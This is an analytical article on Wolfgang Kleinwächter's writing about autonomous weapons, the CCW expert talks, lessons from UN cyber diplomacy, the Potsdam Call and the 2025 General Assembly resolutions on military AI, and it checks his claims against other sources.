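# Wolfgang Kleinwächter on military AI, autonomous weapons and the CCW talks

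## The weapons talks, and what Kleinwächter took from cyber diplomacy

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats often write LAWS, with an L for "lethal". Since 2014, states have discussed whether to prohibit such weapons, restrict them or leave them to existing law. The talks take place mainly in Geneva and, since 2023, also at the UN General Assembly in New York. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a German scholar of internet policy, has followed them as a commentator and an organiser of panels. He came to them from the negotiations over how states should behave in cyberspace, which taught him much of what he expects of the weapons talks.

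Kleinwächter is professor emeritus of internet policy and regulation at Aarhus University in Denmark. He sat on the board of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, from 2013 to 2015, and later on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an expert group that drafted norms for states and companies. He writes mainly for CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure and policy, and DENIC, the registry for German domain names. His CircleID profile lists essays going back to 2011, and his DENIC author page carries the monthly and quarterly reports he compiles for the registry.

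Kleinwächter argues a case in his essays and mostly records events in his reports. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2024*, he reports that participants at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual discussion forum on internet policy, criticised the large technology companies for paying so little towards it. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2025*, he makes the same complaint himself and calls the companies' stinginess "a shame". But he also reuses material between the two. His paragraph on two 2024 General Assembly resolutions about military AI appears almost word for word in both texts, and both give the number of one resolution as 78/239, although resolutions of the 79th session have numbers beginning with 79. Agreement between an essay and a report therefore does not confirm a fact.

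### The forums and how they decide

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2013 they instructed their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record kept by Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory. The treaty's 2016 Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Its meetings are open to all CCW members, non-members, international organisations and NGOs.

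For 2024 to 2026 the group had a mandate to work out by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether it would be legally binding. Delegates could therefore draft the contents of an agreement without conceding that there would be a treaty. They worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Campaigners were critical of this arrangement and wanted the work to go on elsewhere. *CCW Report Vol 11 No 4*, a bulletin on the talks from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, called the caveats a way "to give an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that most governments still considered the CCW the right place in 2025.

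The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, decides by vote. No single state can block a resolution, but resolutions on weapons are not binding. States vote on each text twice, first in committee and then in the full Assembly. In CircleID's *UN and Cybersecurity* (2023), dated 20 December, Kleinwächter reported that states had adopted Austria's first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions. The full Assembly did not vote until two days later. The Arms Control Association's *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up* gives the result of that vote as 152 to four, so his figures must come from the committee vote.

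He is also imprecise about whether the older talks are part of the UN. In *UN Cyber Diplomacy II*, published on CircleID in late 2024, he wrote that states had negotiated on these weapons for a decade "outside the UN". The CCW is a UN treaty, and his wording was better the year before, when he wrote that it is not a body of the General Assembly.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are separate from both. Governments held them in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. They cover all kinds of military AI, and each ends with a non-binding document that governments can choose to endorse. An advisory body, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), grew out of the first summit.

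### Definitions and the two tiers

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross describes weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", and adds that their users will probably not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". Bruun and her co-authors give a common wording in which the weapon can identify, select and engage targets. India, Japan and Singapore want all three abilities in the definition because it might otherwise include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the talks too far. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on "lethal". Most other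 states would drop the word, since a weapon that only injures people or wrecks buildings might otherwise fall outside the rules. Each of these choices affects which weapons a future agreement would cover, which helps explain why the argument has lasted so long.

The two-tier approach has the widest support of any proposal. States would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest under international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL is the law of armed conflict, and among other things it requires attackers to distinguish between fighters and civilians.

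Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles until it finds something to hit. Its sensor responds only to the radar of one model of air-defence vehicle. It can search a ten-kilometre square of empty desert for thirty minutes, then disarms itself and drops to the ground. The officer who launches it cannot say which vehicle it will strike, or whether it will strike any. But she knows what sort of object it can strike, where, and until when, and she can check beforehand whether civilians are in the area. If the same drone instead carried software that classified people and vehicles as hostile on its own, and was sent over a province with towns in it with no time limit, nobody at the launch site could predict what it would attack a week later, or confine the damage.

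A two-tier instrument would ban the second weapon. The first would stay lawful, on conditions much like those its makers built in. Digital Watch records that in 2023 the GGE named the same kinds of limits, on types of target and on the duration and scope of an operation. The hard cases lie between the two munitions. If the half hour were extended to a week, or the box were moved to a coast where civilian traffic passes, it would be unclear which tier applied. Bruun and colleagues report that states still disagree on that question.

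Kleinwächter presents the two-tier approach as more settled than it is. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, he writes that the only outcome of the talks so far is "an agreement" on guiding principles and on the two-tier approach. The GGE did draw up ten principles in 2018 and added one in 2019, but the SIPRI chapter describes only growing support for the two-tier approach.

He also draws the line between the tiers in a different place. In his version, states would ban weapons that are "out of human control", as they have banned chemical and biological weapons, and would tie weapons under human control to the Geneva Conventions. In the version that Bruun and her co-authors describe, states would ban weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. The second ban is more modest, because the GGE already concluded in 2019 that states must not use weapons incapable of meeting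 IHL. A ban on weapons without human control would add a new rule, unless IHL already requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that it implicitly does. The United States treats human judgement and control as useful guidance on how to comply, not as a legal requirement in itself.

Many states and campaigners used to ask for "meaningful human control". The chair's draft now calls this standard "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase meant to let the required degree of control vary with the situation. A November 2024 version of the rolling text included a ban on weapons that operate without it. So Kleinwächter's summary resembles the draft fairly closely, but it doesn't mention that the talks operate by consensus and that the draft commits nobody.

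### The lessons of cyber diplomacy

Kleinwächter had mentioned autonomous weapons in his writing by 6 January 2018, though only briefly. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2018* (2018), he predicted "a hidden cyber arms race", in particular with LAWS, and expected talk of a moratorium on their development. His reports for DENIC that year covered the GGE's April and August meetings in one item each. His first extended treatment appears to be the final section of his December 2023 essay on cybersecurity, and the first title on his CircleID list to name the weapons dates from late 2024. Little of his writing on the subject predates 2024, but he developed the analysis he applies to it earlier, in his work on cyber diplomacy.

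Since 1999 the First Committee has considered what states may do to one another through computer networks. A series of small expert groups took up the question, each also called a GGE but unconnected with the one on weapons. In 2015 one of them agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, including one that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly later endorsed them. Kleinwächter treats these norms as the central achievement of cyber diplomacy. In the *Outlook 2026* he calls them the most relevant cybersecurity framework "in international law", which is careless, since they are voluntary. In his essays of 2023 and 2024 he says plainly that they do not bind states.

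The next body was the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which was open to all 193 UN members and which he dates to 2020. Its members disagreed mainly over whether to negotiate a treaty. Russia and China wanted new, binding norms. Western governments preferred a "Programme of Action", under which states would first report on how they apply the eleven existing norms, to reveal any gaps. In late 2023 the First Committee adopted both sides' resolutions, France's by 158 votes to 10 and Russia's by 112 to 52. Members also disagreed over who could attend. Russia kept more than a dozen organisations, including the World Economic Forum, out of the formal sessions, and Ukraine blocked a Moscow university.

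Even so, the group agreed in its October 2023 report on a directory of points of contact, which it launched in May 2024. Kleinwächter often mentions this directory. Each government names an office that others can call. If a state suffers a cyberattack and suspects another, its officials can call that state's office to ask what is going on before they retaliate. He compares this to the "red telephone" that Washington and Moscow installed after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and notes that European states had already tried a similar system through the OSCE, the regional security organisation, with good results.

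The comparison conveys the purpose well but leaves out a difficulty. In 1963 each capital knew whose missiles it feared, whereas the victim of a cyberattack first has to guess whom to call. In 2018 Kleinwächter himself listed attribution among the fundamental differences between the United States and China.

The OEWG also started a roundtable and an online portal to help poorer countries build up their defences. In July 2025 it agreed by consensus to be replaced by a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* dates the forum's first substantive session to 20–24 July 2026, after six rounds of expert groups since 2004 and two rounds of the OEWG. An earlier inaugural session left open many questions about how the forum would work, according to Digital Watch's *Weekly newsletter*.

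Kleinwächter reasons from this record, roughly, that governments that distrust each other can still agree where their interests overlap. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2023* (2023), written in the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine, he cited the previous month's cyber resolutions as evidence that "even in wartimes, there are windows for cooperation". The steps that states agree on are small: confidence-building measures such as the directory, which lower the risk of a misunderstanding, and capacity-building, which hardly anyone opposes. In January 2026 he wrote that "all the diplomatic exchanges did not stop the digital arms race" and that it would be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough in digital disarmament from the Global Mechanism. In his view, a few more measures of the same sort would already count as success. He then describes similar "limited progress" on autonomous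 weapons, where talks have been "moving in circles" for years.

That last step only describes the weapons talks up to that point. The forecast for weapons comes from the parallel with the cyber talks, which is uneven. Both sets of talks produced eleven non-binding points and then stalled on whether to write a treaty. But Russia campaigns for a binding treaty on cyberspace and voted against even a resolution to study autonomous weapons. Its position seems to depend on which capabilities a treaty would affect, so a diplomat who had learned only from the cyber talks would have guessed wrong. The need for consensus also did not prevent results in the OEWG, where every state could accept a telephone list because joining it did not require giving up a weapon. The GGE's task was to say which weapons some of its own members would have to give up or use differently, so Kleinwächter's pessimism may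 be better founded for weapons than for cyber.

Faulting the cyber talks for the arms race is also a little odd, since neither the norms nor the contact directory limits what a state may buy or build. Kleinwächter gives the shortfall different weight for different audiences. In a July 2025 message to a mailing list on the review of the UN's information-society summits, he called the Global Mechanism one of "the biggest success stories" of that process (quoted in Muthusamy 2025). Six months later, he described the contact directory to CircleID's readers as "small but good".

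He defends talking itself for a simpler reason: he hopes that governments will not use force against each other as long as they keep talking. Russia and Ukraine are a difficult case for that hope, because both could take part in the same working group throughout their war.

Kleinwächter has also drawn on the weapons talks when discussing AI in general. On a panel in June 2025, he noted that ten years of these talks had not produced a clear definition, and he cited this as a reason to doubt that binding rules for AI in general would come easily, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies* (2025).

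### "Internet-based" weapons

Kleinwächter opens the *Outlook 2026* with the fear of a war fought with "Internet-based lethal autonomous weapon systems". He had already described LAWS as a "type of new cyber weapons" in DENIC's *Q2/2018*. He bases the label partly on a factual claim, that the internet is now fully part of military operations, in attack and in defence. He had gone further in a 2024 essay for GISWatch, *The role of governments in policy and regulation in the digital sphere*, writing that everything is now "cyber" or "digital", including the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The IGF (2024) announcement of a session he helped to organise also warned that AI-based weapons could undermine "the functioning of the Internet".

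The label matches how he classifies the subject. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), he announces the Global Mechanism's July session and the GGE's September session together, under cyber security. Others have paired the topics, including UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations*, but pairing them is a weaker claim than calling one a type of the other.

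The label does not describe the weapons accurately. The ICRC's and SIPRI's definitions rightly don't mention a network. A remotely piloted drone needs a link to its pilot, which an enemy can jam. A weapon that finds its own target can keep working without a link, which is a large part of its military appeal. Some weapons have chosen targets without the internet for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships has used its own radar to detect and shoot down incoming missiles since around 1980. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1990s, homes in on enemy radar with no operator steering it.

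The label better fits drones flown over satellite links, software that sifts intelligence, and the data and updates that a weapon's makers rely on before anyone launches it. Several of Kleinwächter's examples are of this kind. In 2023 he cited drones in Ukraine and the Israeli army's use of facial recognition to identify Hamas fighters in Gaza. A piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions above, and neither is a program that proposes a name to an officer who then orders the strike. These systems raise serious questions, and the REAIM summits were set up to cover military AI this broadly. A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons might not cover them, but it would have to cover a munition that never goes online.

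## Panels and the Potsdam Call, December 2024 to August 2025

Within seven months Kleinwächter moderated three panels on autonomous weapons at internet policy meetings. The first took place at the IGF in Riyadh on 16 December 2024, and he called it the first discussion of the subject at any IGF. The second followed on 12 May 2025 in Strasbourg at EuroDIG, the IGF's European counterpart, and the third on 26 June at the next IGF in Lillestrøm, near Oslo. In Lillestrøm he said he wanted to take the subject "out of the hand of a small group". Transcripts of the panels appear in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), EuroDIG's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) and Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Software produced the transcripts and misrendered the arms company Helsing as "Helsinki",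 so they are more reliable for the speakers' arguments than for their exact words.

### Austria's outreach

The Austrian government was behind the series. The IGF (2025) session page lists Austria's foreign ministry as organiser of the Lillestrøm panel and Kleinwächter as moderator, both in the room and online, and rapporteur. Austria had sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. In April 2024 it held a conference in Vienna, where its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment", according to The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"*. Austrian diplomats repeated the phrase at all three panels.

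Ambassador Stefan Pehringer said in Lillestrøm that Austria wanted a debate outside Geneva because the expert talks there, though valuable, had not led to negotiations. Consultations in New York could take up ethical, technological and security questions neglected in Geneva, and they included delegations that had not yet been able to take an active part. He wanted a binding instrument by 2026, the date set in a joint appeal by UN Secretary-General Guterres and Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. They renewed the appeal three years after first making it and warned that the risks had grown. In Strasbourg, Pehringer's colleague Aloisia Wörgetter said Austria had tried and failed to bring defence under the Council of Europe's AI convention.

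According to the captions in IGF's *OF 73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weopon Systems* (2024), Austria's opening speech in Riyadh left room for strictly regulated uses of the technology instead of asking for a total ban.

Gerald Folkvord of Amnesty International Norway thanked Austria for taking the subject out of the "exclusive club" of the CCW. In Riyadh, the Dutch ambassador Ernst Noorman had described the CCW as very inclusive. (Kleinwächter introduced Noorman as the GGE's chair, but the chair was a colleague of his named in den Bosch.) Noorman also argued that the presence of all the large military powers makes agreement harder to reach but more effective. Given the consensus rule, "exclusive club" describes who has the power to decide at the CCW better than it describes who may attend.

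The panels did more to reach a wider public than to bring in more governments. No serving official from the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel spoke at any of them. In Lillestrøm the speeches filled the hour, leaving no time for audience questions.

### Delegation and the commander's intent

Benjamin Tallis spoke in Strasbourg and Lillestrøm for Helsing, a German company that makes drones and the software that links sensors to weapons. He argued that autonomous weapons continue an old practice, because armies have always delegated limited tasks. In his view, a commander can trust a machine on much the same terms as a subordinate whom the army has trained and tested. A pilot who fires a missile at a target beyond visual range already leaves part of the job to the missile. He also cited the "smart" anti-tank mines of the 1980s and sea mines that react to the pressure of a passing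 ship.

Anja Kaspersen represented the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE and, as a disarmament official in Geneva, had earlier overseen some of the CCW's work. She thought the comparison with a subordinate fails because of what soldiers call commander's intent, the purpose behind an order. If a platoon has orders to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross, and the refugees take another road, a good lieutenant will see that the bridge no longer matters and move the platoon. A machine ordered to hold the bridge would have to work out the purpose from a situation its designers never described, which Kaspersen called "nearly impossible".

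Tallis replied that AI helps to restore the commander's intent, because software that sorts large amounts of battlefield data leaves officers free for the key decisions. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Kaspersen's question about the weapon that has to interpret an officer's order.

Some of Kaspersen's evidence is now dated. In Lillestrøm she cited then-new studies, from Apple and Salesforce among others, in which reasoning models failed at multi-step problems, but later models can handle far longer chains of reasoning. Her point about procurement depends less on how capable current models are. She said that most armies buy their AI, often already trained on data that has little to do with the place where they will use it. Tallis said that Helsing builds its own AI and works closely with the soldiers who use it. Kaspersen accepted this about his company, but she saw more and more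 off-the-shelf buying in the industry as a whole.

Folkvord objected on different grounds, arguing that armies have never delegated responsibility to weapons and that it has always stayed with the people who use them. A listener in Strasbourg had already asked Tallis who should answer for unlawful deaths after software chose the targets. Tallis compared the problem to the My Lai massacre of 1968, where one could blame the men who did the killing, those who failed to stop them or the chain of command. The example supports Folkvord's argument more than Tallis's, because a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley for My Lai, and no court can try a missile. If a machine takes over a soldier's task, there is one person fewer to prosecute, and the law has to make someone else responsible.

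Ram Mohan, an internet executive with a background in software, had raised a harder problem in Riyadh. If the people supervising a system cannot tell how it reached its conclusion, they have only intuition to go on. Kleinwächter took this to mean that human control might exist "just on paper". Mohan concluded that researchers should understand such systems much better before diplomats write a treaty. Kevin Whelan of Amnesty International started from the same difficulty but concluded that meaningful control is a legal standard and that nobody should deploy a weapon that fails it. Whelan's answer seems better for weapons already in use, since research could take years, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as control.

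### Deterrence, the arms race and China's terms

Kleinwächter brought up deterrence in Lillestrøm. He said many people now defend automated weapons as a way "to save peace, not to promote war". He called this an interesting dimension but did not say whether he believed it. Tallis soon cited him for the point.

Tallis wanted Europe to be so well armed that Vladimir Putin would not risk an attack. He argued that an arms race is bad but losing one to authoritarian states would be worse. He presented ethical care as a competitive advantage for democracies. When Ambassador Pehringer warned of an Oppenheimer moment, Tallis agreed "fully" but recommended an article in which his boss, Gundbert Scherf, called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

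Deterrence is a good argument for strong armed forces, and perhaps for large numbers of drones, but a weaker one for weapons that choose their own targets. Tallis himself described that technology as in its infancy and not something Helsing particularly worked on. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, gave a better reason in the same session when he said that forces under attack from hypersonic missiles or a mass of drones need computers to respond in time. But this mostly supports defensive systems that fire at incoming objects, which a two-tier instrument could allow with limits.

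The arms-race argument is a much stronger objection to one country giving up a weapon alone than to a treaty, since states make treaties so that rivals accept limits together. Peixi Xu, a professor at the Communication University of China, offered some evidence that rivals might do so. As he understood the official position, China would be "very much ready" to accept a total ban if the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom did. He also objected to Tallis's habit of treating China and Russia as one bloc.

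The offer hardly constrains Beijing while the others refuse. China also defines unacceptable weapons narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the GGE lists among their features that nobody can stop them once they are running, and few armies would want such a weapon. Still, Xu's remark suggests that the race depends partly on what each government expects of the others, though nobody can test his claim until one of the three powers acts.

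Even then, states might not comply. Chris Painter, a former US cyber ambassador who spoke on all three panels, said in Strasbourg that he had little confidence in short-term progress. In Riyadh he had suggested starting with norms of behaviour and building towards a treaty. In Lillestrøm he asked what either would be worth if states ignored it and nobody held them to account. He was drawing on the cyber norms, whose meaning states now dispute. This is awkward for Kleinwächter, who thinks highly of those norms. In Strasbourg he thanked Painter for a "realistic outlook" and said that the subject had to be discussed all the same. He made the modest suggestion that the two-tier approach cuts the problem into smaller pieces, which are probably easier to negotiate.

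### The Potsdam Call

After Lillestrøm, Kleinwächter and 33 others signed a public appeal, the Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems. He published it with an introduction in CircleID's *Learning from History* (2025). Members of the Leibniz Society of Sciences, a learned society in Berlin, initiated the appeal, and six signatories list their membership. The 34 signatories come from 21 countries, as he writes. They include Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and five people from the panels: Cerf, Mohan, Xu, Olga Cavalli, dean of Argentina's defence university, and Jimena Viveros, a member of GC REAIM. Tallis, Kaspersen and Painter are not on the list, and no signatory gives an affiliation in Russia, Israel or Ukraine. Kleinwächter calls all the signatories academics, although Mohan is the strategy chief of a domain-name company and Viveros runs an AI firm.

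The group sent the Call to António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and to Annalena Baerbock, president of the 80th General Assembly, hoping to contribute to the talks in New York that autumn.

The Call begins with 1945, the year of Hiroshima and Nagasaki but also of a new order under the UN Charter. Ten years later, in the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a group of scientists urged governments to prevent nuclear war. According to the Call, their appeal "had a lasting effect", as no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The Call then likens AI to the bomb as a scientific breakthrough that has set off an arms race.

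The signatories grant that nuclear weapons destroy on a mass scale, while autonomous weapons allow targeted strikes. The danger they see in autonomous weapons is the loss of meaningful human control. They warn that governments may resort to violence more readily if machines make life-and-death decisions, and that large deployments could cause destruction beyond what existing law and ethics can handle. They quote Pope Francis, who told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. They answer the charge of naivety by pointing out that bitter adversaries agreed on disarmament in the 1960s and 1970s, though they admit that governments at war may consider every option. They end by asking leaders to keep decisions over life and death in human hands and to settle conflicts in accordance with international law.

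The Call is a general request. It contains no draft rule, no deadline and no mention of the CCW or the two tiers. Kleinwächter links it to the 2026 target in his introduction, which is also the only place the phrase "Internet-based" appears.

The claim about a lower threshold for violence had come up in Strasbourg. A young participant asked Tallis whether democracies would overuse weapons that put none of their own people at risk, citing American drone strikes under Barack Obama. Tallis answered that the time of wars of choice is over and that Ukraine is losing people despite its drones. His answer fits a war between comparable armies, but not the case she had asked about, in which a government wants to strike a much weaker enemy.

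Some of the historical details are wrong, though the errors don't damage the argument. The Call dates the adoption of the UN Charter to July 1945, but delegates in San Francisco adopted it on 25 June and signed it the next day. The Call dates the Potsdam Agreement to 1 August, as the document itself does. Russell presented the Manifesto in July 1955, almost three months after the death of Einstein, who had signed it in his last days. Kleinwächter himself writes that 193 governments signed a UN declaration in 2003, when the UN had 191 members.

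### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The claim about the Manifesto is more serious, because the Call relies on it as proof that appeals by scientists work. By July 1955 governments had gone ten years without using a nuclear weapon, even though the United States had fought the Korean War in that time. Fear of retaliation, a growing taboo and some luck could all explain why none was used in the decades that followed. The Manifesto did lead to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met and helped lay the groundwork for arms control, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than preventing nuclear war. Meanwhile, the world's stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads in 1955 to more than 60,000 in the 1980s.

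The Call also omits an important part of the Manifesto's argument. Russell and Einstein wrote that people must stop asking what steps would bring their own side military victory, "for there no longer are such steps". The Call replaces the quoted words with an ellipsis. Both sides could see that neither would win a war with hydrogen bombs, but armies buy autonomous weapons because they hope to win with them.

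Speakers in Riyadh had already warned against the comparison. Noorman was "very wary" of historical parallels. Cerf recalled a day and a half of discussion at the Ditchley Foundation, a policy forum, about whether nuclear deterrence had lessons for cybersecurity. The participants had found the two quite different. Viveros called AI "a very different monster". Both Cerf and Viveros still signed the Call. It acknowledges a difference in what the weapons do to their targets, but Cerf and Viveros had been talking about how hard AI is to contain.

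Verification is the clearest example of the difficulty. The signatories do not say which agreements of the 1960s and 1970s they mean, but the best known is probably SALT I of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow capped their missile launchers. Each could check the other by satellite because missile silos are large and don't move. Autonomy depends mostly on software. As Marischka notes in *Ausdruck*, the magazine of the German antimilitarist group IMI, a manufacturer can make a drone more autonomous with a simple update while it is in a depot. Inspectors could not detect that change by counting drones.

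Dual use makes this worse. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and measurable. Viveros pointed out that people have used AI for both civilian and military purposes from its beginnings, that some of it is open source, and that it is harder to trace than a uranium plant. She still wanted an oversight authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but did not say what its inspectors would measure. A closer precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the military use of biology, a science with many civilian uses, but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

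The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, while a member of the Riyadh audience described a drone that costs around $500 and can destroy a tank worth $10 million. Cavalli, who was on the Riyadh panel, said that developing countries find the technology extremely expensive. Both may be right, since a trained force with modern systems costs far more than a single drone, but a treaty would have to cover the cheap weapons as well.

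Low prices also bring in more producers. In 1972 two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear warheads, so an agreement between them covered most of the danger. Enders, also in *Ausdruck*, describes Munich as a European capital of arms start-ups focused on drones, software and AI. Cerf said in Riyadh that the proliferation of AI "has already happened".

So the nuclear treaties are a poor model for controlling these weapons, although they show that enemies can bargain. Tallis offered another precedent in Strasbourg. He said states usually regulate a new weapon only after they have tried it and found it too terrible or not useful enough, as with gas after the First World War. That precedent fits weapons already in use better than the nuclear one does. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a counterexample, because states banned the weapon without inspectors and before any army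 had used it widely. But they gave up little by banning it, and many armies want autonomous weapons much more.

### Reception

There is little documented response to the Call, and it comes from circles close to the signatories. FIfF (2025), a German association of computer scientists who work for peace, printed the Call in German in the September issue of its magazine. The same issue carries an article on military AI by Hans-Jörg Kreowski, who signed the Call. The German version refers to the loss of "human control", without the disputed word "meaningful".

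In October the lawyer Joanna Kulesza, another signatory, discussed the Call in a commentary for the Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank. She stresses that it does not demand a total ban. She also attributes to it proposals it does not contain, including a role for NATO and the European Defence Agency in setting standards. She goes further than the Call by advising Poland to review the autonomous systems its forces have or plan to buy, and to write national rules for them. She says the signatories submitted the text to the UN Secretary-General, but mentions no reply.

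## UN votes, REAIM and the stalled expert talks, September 2025 to October 2026

In the autumn after the Potsdam Call, governments discussed autonomous weapons first in Geneva and then in New York. Kleinwächter covered both rounds for DENIC. In September 2025 he reported that the negotiations "intensify", but in January 2026 he wrote that the debate had been "moving in circles" for years, and in March that the talks "remain deadlocked". Meanwhile, delegates kept working on the draft, and more governments said they were ready to negotiate. His assessments differ partly because he focused on the text in September and later on the few powers that resisted it.

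### The Geneva session of September 2025

The GGE's autumn session closed on 5 September 2025 without adopting the rolling text. The text remained the chair's draft, and participants were still proposing changes to it in January 2026. In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in September 2025*, however, Kleinwächter reported that the session had ended on 12 September with the "adoption" of the text. In his longer survey, DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment from July to September 2025*, he wrote that delegates had agreed on its essential elements on 6 September.

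The main news from Geneva was a statement that Brazil read out for a group of states, which considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. Kleinwächter counts 41 governments. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November and brought the group to 46. That implies 42 in September, so Kleinwächter may have left out Brazil itself. He describes the statement as a call to open formal negotiations immediately. In the campaign's milder account, the states said they were ready to move towards negotiations and asked others to support that goal.

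The four newcomers joined at the CCW's annual meeting on 12 November. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 13, No. 5*, and delegates skipped the general debate. They scheduled two more GGE sessions for 2026, in March and from late August to early September, and the Review Conference for 16 to 20 November.

In the quarterly survey, Kleinwächter also states as fact that armies have used autonomous weapons in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. This may be true, but Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, reported ahead of the Review Conference that the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used one. It mentioned media reports of Ukrainian drones with AI on board and of American forces using AI to identify targets, but a person may still have controlled the strikes.

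### The three resolutions of December 2025

The subject then moved to the First Committee in New York. Kleinwächter announced a majority "in favour of negotiations" in the heading of his item in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in October 2025*, and reported that more than 100 states backed Austria's draft resolution. In the more cautious sentence he quotes from the draft, Austria asked states "to work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", with a view to "future negotiations". It set no date for those negotiations, so a government could vote for the text and still oppose opening them in 2026.

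The General Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December as resolution 80/57, along with two others on military AI. Kleinwächter gives his fullest account of all three in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*. The table shows the votes as he reports them there, except that Argentina's vote against 80/23 comes from his CircleID outlook for 2026.

| Resolution | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents he names |
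|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/57 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 80/58 | AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 80/23 | AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

In resolution 80/57 the Assembly noted "substantial progress" in the talks and referred to Guterres's call for a two-tier treaty. Support for such a treaty is narrower than the 164 votes in favour suggest, since only 46 states had told the CCW they were ready to move towards negotiations. The CCW's smaller membership explains only part of the gap. In January Kleinwächter called the resolution's language "vague" and regretted that states could not reach consensus even on that.

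Kleinwächter lists the United States among the opponents without mentioning that it had voted for Austria's resolutions in 2023 and 2024. The reversal hardly affects the result in New York, where the majority is enormous, but it matters more in Geneva, where the United States has now joined Russia, which had long been able to block a decision. China, Poland, Iran and Turkey abstained. Kleinwächter also reports that on 17 December, sixteen days after Russia voted no, Vladimir Putin told defence ministry leaders to expand the use of AI in "autonomous combat platforms".

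In Resolution 80/23, the Assembly wants humans to keep control of the systems through which governments detect a nuclear attack, pass on warnings and transmit orders. Kleinwächter warns that in the worst case the world could become the victim of an AI hallucination. The best-known precedent involved a simpler machine, a Soviet early-warning system that reported in September 1983 that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and reported a false alarm. If software had weighed the warning for him and recommended a response, he might have had less room for that doubt.

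Kleinwächter names seven of the nine nuclear-armed states among the opponents and asks whether this is a "wake-up call". (In the CircleID essay he calls four of them "Non-Nuclear-Weapon States", evidently a slip.) The votes are less alarming than they look. The United States, the United Kingdom and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in 2024. The resolution covers much more than the decision to launch. A government could vote "no" because it wants AI to sort radar data or route messages, while still wanting humans to decide whether to launch.

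The Assembly's resolution 80/58 dealt with military AI in general, including its benefits. It scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 on the legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. In his DENIC survey Kleinwächter expected them in spring, but in his CircleID essay he expected them in summer. He found this resolution the most encouraging because companies, engineers and academics could take part.

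### The multistakeholder argument and REAIM

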